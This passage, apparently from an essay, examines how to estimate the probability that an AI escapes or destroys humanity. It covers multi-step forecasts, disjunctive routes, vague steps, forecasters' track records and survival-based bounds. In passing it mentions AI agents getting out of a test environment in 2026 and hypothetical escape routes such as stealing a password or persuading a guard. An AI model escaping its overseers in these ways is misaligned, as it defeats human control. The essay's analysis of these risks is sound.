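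Alexander also warns that a conditional forecast doesn't show causation. For example, the economy may be more likely to do badly if the Democrats win an election, but only because a bad economy helped them win. The chain rule uses ordinary conditional probability, so a reader should count everything an explosion would reveal about the world, whether or not the explosion caused it. A government deciding whether to prevent an explosion would instead need to estimate the explosion's effects.

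### Treating one route as the only one

The chain describes one way for an AI to escape for good. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment without any intelligence explosion, so there are other ways to get out. If the five figures are right, the full probability of a lasting escape is therefore higher than their product.

A reader can estimate the rest by asking what might happen if each step were false. With the middle values, the probability that people build human-level AI but no explosion follows is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. If the chance of a lasting escape in that case is 10%, this adds 4.5 percentage points to the original 17%, for a total of about 21.5%.

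Other branches add less. For example, thieves might steal a superintelligence that didn't want to leave. The probability that such an AI exists and its makers can't predict it is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4, or about 16%. A 5% chance of theft would add 0.8 percentage points, if a stolen copy counts as an escape.

The 10% is a guess. No disclosed escape is known to have lasted, but this branch covers all the human-level AIs that companies might run over several decades. At 30%, this branch would add 13.5 points, nearly as much as the chain itself. An escaped human-level AI would probably do less harm than an escaped superintelligence, so it makes sense to keep the two figures separate if the main worry is harm.

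Early defenders of the intelligence explosion also argued that it could happen in several ways. In a draft, Muehlhauser compared it to the evolution of eyes, which can happen in many ways, and added that people tend to underestimate how likely such events are. This kind of claim is *disjunctive*, meaning that it is true if at least one of several things is true, while a *conjunctive* claim is true only if all of them are.

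Kruel (2011), in *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?*, replied with the example of predicting that Mary will buy something at the supermarket. The prediction sounds disjunctive if we list reasons she might go, such as being hungry, thirsty or in need of a coffee machine, but conjunctive if we say she must have money, need something and find the shop open. Suppose there is a 50% chance that she has money and the shop is open, and each of the three reasons independently has a 40% chance of applying. The chance that at least one reason applies is then 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, so the chance that she buys something is about 39%. Adding more reasons can't raise this above the 50% chance that she has money and the shop is open.

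Kruel argued that all the routes to disaster from AI depend on general AI and explosive self-improvement. This was a fair criticism of anyone who listed many routes and ignored what they had in common. But a commenter noted that any such claim can be written either as a list of alternative routes or as a list of shared requirements, so asking which one it "really" is can't settle anything. Another complained that Kruel hadn't said what self-improvement requires. The events of 2026 also count against his argument, since they show that an AI can escape and do some damage without an intelligence explosion.

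Someone who remembers to look for other routes can easily overestimate the chance of escape. Suppose a reader lists seven ways for an AI to get out, such as stealing a password or persuading a guard, and gives each a 10% chance. Adding these gives 70%. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 52%. But all seven require the AI to try, and if there is only a 20% chance of that, the chance of escape can't exceed 20%. The reader can avoid this mistake by first estimating the chance that the shared requirement is met, and then the chance that at least one route works if the AI tries.

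A long list of dangers can mislead just as a long list of obstacles can. Harms imagines somebody who asks whether humanity will survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years. A 1% risk in any one year sounds modest, but 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of catastrophe over the century. The estimate is misleading because nobody has a separate reason to think that, say, 2093 carries a 1% risk.

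### Steps that are too vague to be wrong

A vague step can seem likely because it claims so little. Kruel notes in the same post that nobody had told him whether Mary was a human or a dog, which would greatly change the prediction. He made a similar complaint about the four claims of 2011.

Nielsen's third event, that the world would become "utterly unrecognizable", is a good example. In the discussion, one reader took this literally and gave it a very low probability, because the continents would still be there. Another said it had already happened for his mother, who couldn't use a computer or understand what her children did for a living. The same words could therefore justify a probability near 0 or near 1. Nielsen said he regretted the phrase, and explained that he meant humans would no longer be the most intelligent beings on Earth.

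Vagueness distorts the estimate most when a step changes its meaning partway through the argument. If step 2 means only that AI will improve itself a good deal, 95% is reasonable. But steps 3 to 5 assume a superintelligence, so they need the stronger version of step 2, which has a probability of 50% in the example. A reader who uses 95% for step 2 and leaves the other figures unchanged gets a total of 32% instead of 17%.

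The remedy is to state what observation would make the step false, and to keep the step's meaning the same in every later step. For example, two people could bet on the claim "Software becomes a thousand times more efficient within five years of step 1". The estimate will usually fall when the wording becomes precise. But Kruel went too far in treating every further detail as another requirement. If an explosion could happen with any of three kinds of AI, describing one of them in detail doesn't make the explosion less likely.

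### Numbers without a track record

Even after all these corrections, the estimates are still guesses. People who have forecast similar things well deserve more trust, so it is worth checking how forecasts of AI have turned out. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored the forecasts of the previous 18 months, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

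| Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters | $90 billion in combined annualized revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
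| Over 1,000 AI researchers (median) | AI solves an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while the leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. According to Todd, things the leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. Alexander reports that even in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one that year.

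Todd attributes his early misses partly to a change in the trend. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, but in early 2025 it wasn't clear that this would last, so he often forecast a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. By the end of 2025 he had corrected this, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

Other forecasts were much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares a survey's median forecasts with the scores at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. On a test of simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60% and AI reached 72.6%. On a test of hacking, the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Todd also says most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

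Most of the misses happened because models improved faster than people expected, so they aren't independent failures. Since they concern how quickly AI becomes capable, they are a good reason to raise the probability that step 1 happens soon, and perhaps a weak reason to raise that of step 2, but they aren't evidence about whether a superintelligence would try to escape. If a reader raises the chance of step 1 by the end of 2030 from 50% to 60%, the five-step total rises from about 9% to 11%. With a deadline of 2100, the chance of step 1 is already 90%, so it has little room to rise.

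Readers can also test their own forecasts. For each of five categories, including video games and mathematics, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) names one task that it gives AI about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one that it gives about a 20% chance. All ten were checked in August. Ten forecasts are too few to reveal much, since even someone whose 80% estimates are exactly right will see all five come true about a third of the time (0.8⁵). After fifty or a hundred forecasts, a habit of guessing too low should be visible.

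Nobody can score the estimates for steps 2 to 5 until step 1 has happened. The closest substitute is probably to score estimates for smaller conditional questions, such as whether an AI that gets out of a test environment next year will still be running a week later.

### Asking what would stop the harm

The chain starts from the present and asks what must happen for an AI to escape. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end. They assume that AI will destroy humanity unless something prevents it, and describe four things that could:

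- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
- Alignment: powerful AIs have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying it.

Cappelen and colleagues calculate the probability of destruction by multiplying the chances that each of these fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each has a 10% chance of success, the probability is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. At 50% each it is about 6%, and at 90% each it is 0.01%. These figures cover the next few thousand years and count a permanent loss of human autonomy as destruction, so they aren't comparable with the 17%.

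This approach makes it harder to dismiss the danger as speculative, because an optimist has to say what will prevent it. For example, someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 50% must be 90% sure that alignment or oversight will work to keep the total risk at 5%. But the approach doesn't avoid the multiple-stage fallacy. The estimate by Bentham's Bulldog has much the same form, and each added safeguard with a middling chance of success would make the danger look smaller.

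The philosopher Leonard Dung points out that an argument for disaster covers only some of the ways a disaster could happen, so it gives a lower bound on the probability of disaster. A survival-based account gives an upper bound because it covers only some of the ways to avoid one. Dung's example of an omitted way to avoid disaster is a world with many superhuman AIs, most of them hostile to human goals, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. Adding a category for "everything else" doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can estimate the probability of things they haven't thought of.

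Cappelen and colleagues accept that their figure is an upper bound but doubt that it is much too high. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons to stay away, such as illness or a better party. It would be odd if the friend stayed away for a reason that wasn't on the list. The comparison isn't very convincing, because people have been to many parties and know why guests don't come, but nobody has watched a civilization deal with superintelligence.

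Dung suggests using both approaches and looking for conflicts. Suppose the reader who got 17% from the chain now asks what would prevent a lasting escape, and gives a 30% chance that AI stays too weak, a 70% chance that a strong enough AI doesn't try, and a 50% chance that the makers stop or reverse an attempt. The probability of a lasting escape is then 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 10.5%. This is meant to be an upper bound, but it is below the chain's lower bound of 17%, so at least one figure is wrong. The error is most likely in the chance that the AI tries, which was 60% in the chain and is 30% here. An explosion might explain some of that gap, but the reader should be able to say how.

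### A checklist

1. For each step, write down an observation that would show it to be false, and keep the same meaning throughout.
2. Estimate each step whole and in parts, and merge neighboring steps that ask nearly the same question. Look for a reason if the answers differ.
3. Before judging a later step, describe how the earlier ones probably came true. Remove any doubt that an earlier step already covers.
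4. Ask how the outcome could still happen if each step were false, and add those branches.
5. When several routes depend on the same thing, count its probability once.
6. Compare past forecasts on similar questions with what happened, and adjust only the steps they concern.
7. Estimate separately what would prevent the outcome, and check that the upper bound isn't below the lower one.
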